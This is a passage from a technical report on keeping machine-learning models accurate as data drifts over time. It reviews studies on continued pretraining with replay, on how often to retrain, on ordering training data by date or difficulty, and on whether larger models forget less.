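Training only on new text gave the best results on the current month but caused the most forgetting. Training on half old and half new text removed nearly all the forgetting and made results on the current month slightly worse. When the peak learning rate was also lowered from one update to the next, this mix did as well on older months as periodic retraining, with 2.6 times less computation.

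The saving comes from reusing one model, and continued pretraining was not better than periodic retraining when both used the same number of tokens. By the end, the updated model had trained on 440 billion tokens, compared with 220 billion for the last model trained from scratch. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion as well, its excess loss was 0.025 on older months and 0.055 on the current month, both worse than with periodic retraining. A team that needs one very good model and won't update it for years has less reason to choose continued pretraining.

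All the methods did far worse on months after their cutoffs, and the small differences in the last column give little reason to expect a slower decline after the final update.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. On current questions from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, training on a mix that was half old text raised the excess loss from 0.045 to 0.065. On a mathematics site, it lowered the excess loss from 0.030 to −0.008. Programming tools change quickly, and old pages describe versions that people no longer use. Older web snapshots were the most useful for mathematics. The effect also differed between two programming libraries. Replay helped on documentation for NumPy, which the early snapshots cover well, and hurt on documentation for the newer PyTorch.

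These are measurements of loss, because Li and colleagues found that accuracy tests based on their dated data were too noisy at this scale. On 22 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, the updated models scored slightly lower than the model trained from scratch on all the months, averaging between 48.8 and 50.1 compared with 50.6.

### Whether updated models learn new facts

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. The main training set had 6 billion tokens. They tested the models directly on factual questions from daily news. Scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers, given here out of 100.

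Scores on news from after the cutoff rose by 4.3 points on average. Five of the six models improved, and the changes ranged from a 9-point gain for OLMo 2 7B to a 1-point loss for Llama 3.2 1B. Scores on news from before the cutoff also rose, by 2.7 points on average, and each model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one point of the original. The researchers reported each model at its best learning rate, so the gains are probably a little larger than a team should expect.

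They attribute the lack of overall forgetting mainly to accidental replay. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in each new snapshot had never appeared in an earlier one, so each snapshot still contained many old pages. A team that trains only on new documents, such as this month's support tickets, doesn't get this protection.

Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. On true-or-false questions about events after Llama 3.1 8B's cutoff, 16.0% of the model's answers changed from wrong to right after training, and 14.2% changed from right to wrong. Across 191 trained versions of the models, each additional corrected answer was associated with about 0.6 additional answers changing from right to wrong.

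Öncel and colleagues also updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, with six months of text each time. Their results form a drift matrix:

| Trained on text through | 2020–2023 news | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 53.6 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| June 2024 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| December 2024 | 55.0 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| June 2025 | 53.5 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 58.9 |

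After three successive updates, the model performed about as well on old news as it had originally, so forgetting did not accumulate. On the newest news, it performed nearly as well as a model updated once on all the text, which scored 59.1.

The last column also shows that much of the improvement can't come from knowledge of new events. The score on questions about early 2025 rose by 8.2 points in total, but 5.9 of those points came from the update that ended in June 2024, before those events happened. The model may have become better at answering this kind of question, or learned background that made later events easier to guess. On a separate set of questions drawn from pages published after all the training text, the six models gained 2.8 points on average. Training a copy on equally good pages from before the cutoff would show how much of the benefit depends on how recent the pages are.

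The experiments also suggest ways to make training cheaper. For two of the three models tested, a broader set of 40 billion tokens worked no better than the 6 billion carefully filtered ones. The two models tracked during training stopped improving within the first third of the run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones, used less memory than full training but was no faster, and it did about as well when the added set was large enough.

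Most of the gains remained after fine-tuning on instructions. Further training on preferred answers increased the gains in OLMo 2 7B but reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B, so teams should test the finished model as well as the pretrained one.

### Why the answers differ

Luu and colleagues found little benefit in recent text, while the two later studies found a clear one, partly because the studies measured different things. Loss counts every token, including website formatting and phrasing that have no effect on a classifier's decision. GPT-2 became better at predicting text from the period it had just trained on, but this rarely improved its performance on the tasks.

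The benefit of training on recent text also depends on whether the text contains the answer. A news article may state who won an election, so a model can learn that fact by predicting the article's words. Unlabelled tweets don't usually state which party their authors belong to, so a model may learn from them that a new slogan exists but still need labelled examples to learn which party uses it. It may also need labelled examples to learn a company's own categories, such as which complaints count as urgent.

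Subjects also change at different speeds, as Thomas and colleagues found. They pretrained small models on the same number of tokens, using web pages either from all years up to a cutoff or from only the last five. They measured how well each model predicted the following year's text. The five-year window usually did better on web pages and on medical papers from PubMed. On arXiv papers, which are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, neither choice had a clear advantage.

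They next continued pretraining each model on a small sample (1.6 million tokens) of PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. The most recent year was always the best choice for PubMed, but it was best in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv. Five-year-old text gave worse results than current text for both sources.

A team can test which pattern its own subject follows. When the researchers compared models trained on the five-year window and on the full history, using the latest year's text as the test, they picked the better model for the next year 97% of the time. Testing on five-year-old text still worked for PubMed and arXiv, but for web pages it was no better than chance. Thomas and colleagues recommend sampling old text less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

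### How an update fails

A team can recognise the common failures by adding the updated model to its drift matrix as a new row. In this hypothetical example, a message classifier with a 2024 cutoff is updated with 2025 data. The scores show percentage accuracy against carefully checked labels.

| Model | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 89 | 91 | 87 |
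| Successful update | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Forgetting | 80 | 84 | 92 |
| Too little new data | 89 | 91 | 88 |
| Errors in the new labels | 84 | 86 | 85 |

Forgetting lowers the scores on older data, to the left of the diagonal, while the score on the newest data rises. More replay or a lower learning rate may fix the forgetting.

A model can learn facts that have changed while forgetting facts that have not, and an average can hide this selective forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests for it with facts from Wikipedia, scoring those that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 separately from a control set that stayed the same. A team that updates a question-answering system should likewise keep separate matrices for changed and stable facts.

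With too little new data, the new row looks almost the same as the old one. This can happen even in a large update if most of it is replay. When Li and colleagues gave every past month an equal share, the last month supplied only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens in the update for that month, and the excess loss on current text was much higher than with a half-and-half mix. To find out whether more labels would help, a team can train on half of its new examples and then on all of them. If accuracy is higher with all of them, labelling more is probably worthwhile.

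Errors in the new labels tend to lower accuracy across the whole row, but the team will see this only if its test labels are correct. If the same labellers made the same mistakes in the 2025 test set, the last cell might be 92% while the older cells fell, as they would with forgetting. Having different people relabel a sample of the 2025 messages would distinguish label errors from forgetting.

Fine-tuning can tolerate some wrong labels. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, fine-tuned a small model to check whether a chatbot's stored answer to one question also fits a new question. Fine-tuning remained useful with up to about 30% of the labels wrong. That figure comes from one narrow task, and consistent mistakes are likely to do more damage than scattered ones because the model learns a false rule from them.

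The same study found that fine-tuning was harmful on several years of customer-support messages because the share of stored answers that were acceptable kept changing. This failure appears only later, so in a drift matrix the updated model's accuracy would be high on the diagonal and then fall quickly to the right of it. Xin and Abouelseoud could detect the problem with a simple test for sudden changes in the labels, which a team can run before training.

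### How often to retrain

Frequent updates keep accuracy high but cost more. A simple model finds the interval with the lowest total cost. Suppose accuracy falls by s points a month after each update, one lost point costs c for every month it lasts, and each retrain costs R. If the team retrains every T months, the loss grows from zero to sT points and averages sT/2. The total cost per month is therefore:

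K(T) = R/T + csT/2

The retraining cost per month falls as T grows, and the cost of lost accuracy rises. Setting the derivative −R/T² + cs/2 to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2R/(cs))

With R = 20,000, c = 2,000 and s = 0.5, T = √40, or about 6.3 months. The total cost is then about 6,325 a month. Nearby intervals cost almost the same:

| Months between retrains | Retraining, per month | Lost accuracy, per month | Total per month |
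|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,667 | 1,500 | 8,167 |
| 6 | 3,333 | 3,000 | 6,333 |
| 12 | 1,667 | 6,000 | 7,667 |

Any interval between four and ten months costs at most 11% more than the minimum, so rough estimates of R, c and s are good enough. The best interval is proportional to the square root of R, so it shortens by a smaller factor than R falls. If R fell by a factor of 2.6, as the computation did in *TiC-LM*, the best interval would shrink from 6.3 months to 3.9. The real change would be smaller, because R also includes the cost of labelling, testing and release.

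The formula assumes that accuracy falls at a constant rate, that each point lost does the same harm, and that every retrain costs the same and restores the model completely. Therefore, s should include only the loss that retraining can recover, which in Agarwal and Nenkova's capitalization task was 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost. If the same proportion held here, s would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5 and the best interval would be ten months.

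The formula also leaves out the delay between collecting the data and releasing the updated model. If that delay is two months, the model has already lost one point of accuracy on its first day. This adds 2,000 a month to the cost however often the team retrains, and only a faster release can reduce it.

Retraining at a fixed interval suits gradual drift but works badly when accuracy drops suddenly, as it might after a new law or the start of a pandemic. A team can handle sudden drops by also retraining when accuracy on a labelled sample falls below a threshold, as Thomson Reuters did in its tests. The formula also does not apply to attacks, because s is not constant when attackers respond to each update.

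## Reordering the training data

Training on recent data requires new text or new labels. A team can also change what a model learns by giving it the same data in a different order. Developers normally shuffle their data, so each batch, the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights, is a random sample of the whole collection. Researchers have proposed three other orders:

- Oldest-to-newest pretraining feeds the model unlabelled text in date order. The aim is a model that knows more recent facts.
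- Oldest-to-newest fine-tuning feeds it labelled examples in date order. The aim is a classifier that keeps up with changes in vocabulary and labels.
- Easy-to-hard ordering, also called curriculum learning, ignores dates and puts simpler text before more complex text. The aim is faster or steadier learning.

### Why order matters

Each training step adjusts the weights to suit the current batch, which partly undoes the adjustments made for earlier batches. A model with a single weight w illustrates this. Suppose each example has a target value y, and each step moves w a fraction η of the way towards it:

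w ← (1 − η)w + ηy

Here η is the learning rate. After T steps, example k contributes a share of η(1 − η)^(T − k) to the final value of w. If η is 0.1, the last example contributes 10% and the example ten steps earlier contributes 3.5%. The last ten examples together contribute 65%.

These shares also depend on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training because smaller steps average out the noise between batches. If η drops to 0.01 for the last ten steps, those ten examples together contribute just under 10%, while the example before them contributes 9% by itself. The newest text can therefore have little influence even if it comes last.

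A real network has billions of weights, so training on new text erases less of what it learned from old text, but the best order still depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this by continuing to train a model of 630 million parameters on web pages and a limited supply of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, the model predicted mathematical text better if that text had come early, mixed with web pages, than if it had all come at the end. When the rate stayed constant, keeping the mathematical text for the end worked best.

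The experiments also varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, the best choice was to lower it only during the last 10–40% of the period that included mathematical text. None of the runs used dated text, but a team that puts its newest text last has good reason to keep the learning rate high until most of that text has been used.

The order of the training data also has a lasting effect on a model's internal activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions about people in sequence, replacing the real names with made-up ones. A simple classifier using the model's activations could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model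 trained on ordered data and then on shuffled data is therefore not identical to one trained on shuffled data throughout.

### Pretraining from oldest to newest

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen et al., 2026) compares two models with 6 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of filtered web pages. One model was trained on shuffled pages, and the other on web snapshots in date order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. After each year's data, the researchers copied the date-ordered model and finished training the copy with a cooldown, 30,000 steps in which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. This produced eight models with training cutoffs from 2018 to 2025.

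KairosQA measures how current the models' knowledge is. It was built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and contains 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets basketball team and "head coach". The answer for each pair changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, so every question names a year. For the Hornets, the correct answer is James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. In the multiple-choice version, the model ranks four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The wrong answers come mainly from neighbouring years. About three-quarters of the questions concern sports teams, coaches or awards.

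The two models finished about level on general tests of language and knowledge. The shuffled model led for the first half of training, and the ordered model caught up in the final third. Their results on KairosQA were very different. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020, and was close to guessing on questions about 2024, even though its training data included pages from that year. The final ordered model did best on recent years:

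| Year in the question | Accuracy of the ordered model |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% |
| 2019 | 33.2% |
| 2020 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | 33.8% |
| 2022 | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 38.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

Even the model's best score was only about 14 points better than guessing. The new knowledge was also concentrated on popular subjects. When the model had to write the answer itself, its F1 score on 2024 facts was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

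Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favours old facts because web snapshots repeat them. A page written in 2020 and left online can appear in every snapshot through 2024, while a page written in 2024 can appear only in that year's. Under shuffling, the older answer appears more often, and no later training stage corrects it.

Ordering the training data weakened the model's knowledge of earlier years. The researchers tried to recover some of it through replay, using a cooldown with half its pages from 2025 and half from 2020. Accuracy on older facts rose slightly in the multiple-choice version, but accuracy on 2021–2025 fell. Changing the proportion of old pages improved accuracy on one period only by reducing it on the other.

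Ordering the data also didn't stop accuracy from declining after the cutoff. Each of the yearly models was most accurate near the end of its own training period and less accurate on the years after it. The ordered model is initially more accurate on recent facts, but Fabre and colleagues give no evidence that its accuracy declines more slowly. A team that uses an ordered model will still have to update it.

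They also compared their models with open models from other developers, including Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All the open models did worse on more recent questions. Larger models within a family were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell in the same way. Some of that fall is unsurprising, because the training data of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, end in December 2023. On questions about 2023 and later, the ordered model beat considerably larger open models.

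These findings depend mainly on KairosQA. On TAQA, an older set of dated questions, nearly every model's F1 score was below 10 out of 100, and the differences between models were too small to support a conclusion.

### Order or a recent final stage

The comparison can't show that date order caused the improvement, because the two models differed in other ways too:

| | Shuffled model | Ordered model |
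|---|---|---|
| Web snapshots | 2020–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Average tokens per year | About 500 billion | About 315 billion |
| Pages used in the cooldown | A mix of all years | The latest year only |

The extra snapshots are probably not the main explanation. Pages from 2025 also describe events in 2024, which gave the final ordered model an advantage on questions about 2024. But the ordered models that stopped in earlier years also did best on their most recent years, without that advantage. The 2018 and 2019 pages produced weaker models, so they are unlikely to have helped.

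The cooldown is harder to rule out. At 4.2 million tokens a step, it covers about 126 billion tokens, all from the latest year. A shuffled model might learn the same recent facts if it had the same final stage. Separating the two explanations would take four models trained on the same pages:

| Main training run | Cooldown on all years | Cooldown on the newest year |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Ordinary training | Recent final stage without date order |
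| Oldest to newest | Date order without a recent final stage | Both |

Fabre and colleagues trained models only with ordinary training and with both changes together. The most useful addition would be a model trained on shuffled data with a recent cooldown, since it is close to the refresh baseline. If it did as well on KairosQA as the model with both changes, there would be no need to reorder eight years of web pages.

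Two of their other experiments come close to this control. In the first, they used pages from 2024 for the cooldown of the ordered model that had reached 2021. Its score on general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%, but they didn't report its score on KairosQA, which would have shown how many recent facts a model can learn from the cooldown alone. The second, the replay experiment, changed only the cooldown. Accuracy fell for recent years and rose for older ones, so the cooldown must account for at least part of the effect.

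Most teams that update a model already train it in date order, because continued pretraining puts the newest text last. In *TiC-LM*, training only on new text improved results for the current month but worsened them for older months, and Fabre and colleagues found the same trade-off in answers to factual questions. Their result is a reason to test date order when pretraining a new model, but it doesn't show that an ordered model would beat a shuffled one that has had an ordinary update.

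### Fine-tuning from oldest to newest

An older study of labelled data included the missing comparison. In *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*, Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020) trained small networks to mark people, organisations and places in tweets. They trained on 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2018 and tested on tweets from 2019. They ran every experiment with two ways of turning words into numbers, GloVe and Flair. GloVe gives a word the same starting numbers everywhere, while Flair takes the surrounding text into account. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over five runs.

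| Training method | With GloVe | With Flair |
|---|---|---|
| All years together | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| One year after another | 68.5 | 74.4 |
| All years together, then 2018 again | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| All years together, with 2018 tweets counted double | 70.6 | 75.5 |

Training on the years one at a time, in date order, gave worse results than training on all of them together. Adding a final pass over the 2018 tweets to the pooled training improved the results by 1.1 points with GloVe and 0.2 with Flair. Part of that gain may come from the extra training rather than from the tweets being recent. The findings may not carry over to pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens a year, because the networks were tiny by current standards and were trained on only 2,000 tweets a year.

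Training in date order sometimes helped in a later study of legal documents. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) fine-tuned classifiers built on LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on six tasks. Four were to assign topics to British or European Union legislation, and two were to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerned. For ordered training, they fine-tuned the model on one period, then continued with the next. They repeated the test at many dates, each time training on everything up to that date and testing on the following period. The scores are average F1 out of 100.

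| Task | Shuffled | Ordered | Ordered with replay | Ordered with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 83.9 | 84.9 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 75.9 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 66.2 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| Articles the court found violated | 69.3 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Articles the applicant said were violated | 74.9 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 75.1 |

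Ordering alone raised scores on both UK tasks by about one point and slightly lowered them on the other four. Santosh and colleagues attribute the losses to the model overfitting to the latest period and losing useful knowledge from earlier ones. When they used a single fixed test period instead, ordering helped on three of the six tasks, so its measured benefit depended on the choice of test period.

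They then added methods that limit forgetting, including replay, LoRA (which trains only a small set of added weights) and elastic weight consolidation (which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier periods). With these methods, ordered training matched or beat shuffled training in nearly every comparison, with a few small exceptions on the articles that applicants had cited. The largest gain with LoRA was 3.2 points, on UK laws with 69 topics.

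However, the researchers didn't try these additions on shuffled data. LoRA can limit overfitting on data in any order, and replay gives the model extra training on old examples, so some or all of the improvement might have appeared without date order. The differences are also small compared with the scores' standard deviations, which range from about 2 to 7 points. A team with dated labels should therefore compare ordered and shuffled training, both with LoRA, and include a shuffled model with a short final pass over the newest labels.

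Santosh and colleagues also tested the opposite idea, training a classifier to depend only on patterns that stay the same across periods. The three methods of this kind scored below ordinary shuffled training on five of the six tasks. In predicting which articles the court found violated, one method reached 76.3, 7 points above shuffled training, but it scored lower than shuffled training did on a version of F1 that gives rare articles the same weight as common ones.

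### Whether ordered models are cheaper to update

Date order might also reduce the training needed for later updates. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested this on invented biographies, which let them control when each fact changed. Each of about 25,000 people appeared in 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. A person's birthday and birthplace stayed fixed, their university and subject changed about three times, and their employer and its city changed about ten times.

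The researchers trained two versions of a model at each of three sizes (110, 350 and 682 million parameters), one on every person's records in date order and the other on the same records shuffled. They then used LoRA to teach each model a new fact, such as a new employer, and counted the training steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The models trained on ordered records needed 27–58% fewer steps to replace a fact than those trained on shuffled records.

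A formula predicts the number of steps, N, before the update begins:

N = D / (ηA‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap that training must close, the difference between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers. If the model gives the old employer a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.001, D is ln(0.9 / 0.001), or about 6.8. The denominator estimates how much of the gap an average step closes. The gradient g₀ measures how strongly each trainable weight affects the loss at the start, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The first step moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, so it reduces the gap by about η‖g₀‖₁. The constant A adjusts for later steps, which usually close more of the gap than the first.

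In the smallest models, trained on records without dates, a typical replacement took 51 steps after ordered training and 88 after shuffled training. The ordered model started with a gap 1.27 times as large, which should have made the update slower, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large. If A is the same for both models, the formula predicts 88 × 1.27 / 2.82 ≈ 40 steps for the ordered model.

The actual number was higher because A depended on the order. In the ordered model, the average step closed about 1.3 times as much of the gap as the first step did, compared with 1.8 times in the shuffled model. Correcting for this gives 40 × 1.8 / 1.3 ≈ 55 steps, closer to the observed 51. An exact match would be surprising, because the 1.3 and 1.8 come only from facts that change over time, while the step counts are medians over all facts. Predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91 across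 all the models.

The ordered models paid for this speed with poor knowledge of the past. Zhao and Zhu explain why by calculating how much a model gains from paying attention to the year:

gain = H(value | fact) − H(value | fact, year)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose a person spent equal time at two employers. In shuffled records, a model that ignores the year has one bit of uncertainty about the employer, and knowing the year removes it. In a stretch of ordered records from one job, the employer is always the same, so the year adds no information. In the smallest models' training data, knowing the year removed 0.69 bits of uncertainty per record when the records were shuffled and at most 0.01 when they were ordered. Learning which answer belongs to which year therefore does little to improve a model's predictions during ordered training, and the model answers questions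 about earlier years badly.

They solved this by mixing the two orders. They shuffled all the records from before 2021 and kept their dates, which taught the model to connect old facts with years. They kept each person's records from 2021 onwards in chronological order and removed half of the dates, which taught the model to give the latest answer when a question doesn't mention a year. Of the arrangements they tested, only this one produced a model that was accurate on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Compared with a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, this model needed 16–44% fewer steps for updates, and the updates damaged 5–57% fewer facts about other people.

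Zhao and Zhu also showed that order alone can determine which answer a model gives. They continued training a small model, first trained on shuffled records, on records it had already seen, including recent ones without dates. When each person's records were in date order, its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 25% to 93%. When the same records were shuffled, its accuracy was 22%. After shuffling, the latest employer could still be identified from the dated records but not from the undated ones. In the ordered version, each person's latest value also came last, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of date order from that of finishing on recent data either.

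The approach also worked on Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers trained further on facts from KairosQA, with old facts shuffled and recent ones in order. Accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and the original model needed about 1.3 times as many steps to learn later updates. The training had included those current facts as questions and answers, so the result doesn't show that the model would do well on facts from ordinary web pages. When tested on KairosQA facts left out of the training, the model got wrong about a quarter of the questions about past years that it had previously answered correctly. A team that uses this method would need to include all the old facts it wants the model to keep.

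Fewer training steps don't slow the loss of accuracy, and they may save only a modest amount of money. In the earlier example, the team's best retraining interval was 6.3 months. Cutting the whole cost of an update by 42% would shorten that interval to 4.8 months, but fewer training steps reduce only part of the cost.

### Easy-to-hard ordering

Sorting text by date puts the material most relevant to future use last, an advantage that sorting by difficulty doesn't have. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), putting the data most relevant to a task at the end is known to help, but there is little evidence that order improves final accuracy when all the data come from the same distribution.

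Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested easy-to-hard ordering on models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from low to high by one of three scores: the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. On all three measures, trained models predicted low-scoring text better.

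The smaller models benefited most from sorting the text. When the text was in random order, models of up to 160 million parameters developed a fault in their output layer late in training, and their loss began to rise. Sorting largely prevented this. At 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat their results at 1 billion parameters as evidence of a lasting advantage.

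The effects on accuracy were uneven even in small models. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of grammar question by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another type by about 14 points. In a small model, reversing the sort by verb variety removed much of the accuracy gain, so the direction of sorting mattered. But sorting also changed when each kind of source appeared in training. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, moved much of the computer code to the beginning. The gains may therefore have come from the order of the sources rather than from difficulty.

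Other studies have found larger benefits, mainly with less training data. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by their estimated influence on the model during training. In the best cases, this beat random order by 12.4 points for RoBERTa models and 4.6 points for Llama models.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested whether such gains come from the order of the data or from leaving out the hardest text. The researchers took three ordered runs whose accuracy had peaked before the end and retrained models on only the data used up to the peak, in random order. These shuffled models did better than models trained on a random sample of all the data, so selection helped. The ordered models did better still, but they had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the stopping point at which the ordered models performed best.

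Elgaar and Amiri used standard benchmarks and didn't test their models on text written after the training data, so their results can't show whether easy-to-hard ordering helps a model keep its accuracy after release. To find out, a developer would need to compare how quickly sorted and shuffled models lose accuracy on newer text.

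## Increasing capacity

A developer can increase a model's capacity, meaning how much it can store and compute, usually by adding parameters. Larger models are generally more accurate from the start. It is less clear whether they also lose less accuracy under natural drift, updates and attacks, and the evidence differs for each.

### Natural drift

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested whether a larger language model goes out of date more slowly. They trained a 287-million-parameter model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They trained a second model of the same design on the same amount of more recent text, including 2018 and 2019 articles that were not in the test set.

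The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test articles | Model trained on older text | Model trained on some text from 2018–2019 | Increase with older text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% |
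| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% |

The gap widened over the two years in all three collections. The 16% figure comes from the collection in which the second model had the largest share of training data from the test period, 35%. It doesn't mean that the older model would get 16% fewer answers right. In a separate test, models answered questions about a 2009 news article they were given. A model trained on text through 2008 and one trained on text through 2009 had the same F1 score, 0.47, because the answers were in the article.

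To test the effect of size, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 448 million parameters on the older news. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller model's, but they found no significant difference in how quickly the two models' performance worsened over time. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text outperformed the larger model, whose training text was two years old.

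That last comparison slightly favors the smaller model, because it had trained on articles from the same months as the test, which no deployed model can do. The larger model was also only 1.6 times the size of the smaller one, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of size on the slope. Fabre and colleagues' 2026 tests of open models had a similar result, with the larger models in each family losing accuracy on recent questions just as the smaller ones did.

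One reason is that extra parameters can't supply information missing from the training text. On words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the 287-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 on all words. Updating the weights on each new batch of articles reduced the 110 to 66 and significantly flattened the slope in two of the three collections. The benefit of updating grew with time, but averaged over the two years, it lowered perplexity on the two news collections by only 1% and 3%, less than the 5.5% reduction from the larger model, which helped immediately.

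Larger models may even lose more accuracy than smaller ones when their pretraining text is old. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained models with 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to different years between 2013 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on labelled data from one year at a time and tested it on every year, using five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. For each year of difference between the pretraining text and the test data, the larger model lost 0.41 points on average and the smaller one 0.08. The larger model lost more on every task except identifying a politician's party from tweets, where it lost 0.28 points a year and the smaller model lost 0.50.

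Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle clues specific to a period. This fits Holzinger and Colletti's finding that the networks with the highest accuracy in their own period often lost the most afterwards. But a comparison of two model sizes can't establish a trend, and a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. Old labels did much more harm than old pretraining text: the larger model lost 2.8 points a year from old labels, and the smaller one lost 2.4. A team with a fine-tuned classifier should therefore usually replace its old labels before it pays for a larger model.

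### What a higher level is worth

Even if a larger model loses accuracy as fast as a smaller one, it gives a team more time before they have to act. Suppose the smaller model starts at 90% accuracy and the larger one at 93%, and both lose 2 points a year. The larger model falls to 90% after 3 / 2 = 1.5 years, so its extra capacity makes up for that much drift. If it lost 2.5 points a year instead, it would fall to 90% after about 14 months.

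The team could also keep the small model and update it every year. If each update restores its accuracy to 90%, the models compare as follows at the middle of each year:

| Year | Small, never updated | Large, never updated | Small, updated every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| 2 | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| 4 | 83% | 86% | 89% |

The large model stays ahead until the small one's second update, at the end of the second year. Over all four years, both average 89%. A larger model is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that can't update for a year or two, for instance because a regulator has to approve every change, but it is less useful to a team that can update easily.

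### Room for new information

Most teams will eventually update the model they choose, and a larger one may forget less when they do. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) bases its argument for this on estimates that a language model can store about 2–4 bits per parameter. Developers who want the best model for a given training budget use roughly 7–20 tokens per parameter. Those who want a small model that is cheap to run use many more, sometimes as many as 60,000.

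A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter can store 0.1–0.2 bits per token, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter can store only about 0.0001–0.0002. Much of the text repeats what came before, so the model doesn't have to store every token separately, but its weights still eventually hold nearly as much as they can. After that, it can learn new information only by overwriting some of what it has stored.

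Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining two small models on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they had each model generate text before fine-tuning and penalised any change in its predictions on that text. The model with 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The model with 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two. The first model had learned less before fine-tuning, so its lack of forgetting doesn't mean it was better at English.

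In another experiment, models of different sizes were trained until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned on Spanish. The larger models forgot less English. With a strong penalty, the small models forgot little but did not reach the target loss on Spanish.

Replay reduced forgetting much more than model size did. Among models fine-tuned on mathematical text without replay, larger ones forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss. Adding replay removed most of the forgetting. A team worried about forgetting should therefore try replay before a larger model.

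The team doesn't need the original training data to limit forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself prevented almost all of this loss. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data. But training Llama to predict that other text in the usual way made it forget more than training on Verilog alone, perhaps because it was learning a second new kind of text.

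Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and each involved one new task rather than years of updates. They support the idea that spare capacity reduces forgetting, but they don't show how much spare capacity today's large models have.

### Small models trained for too long

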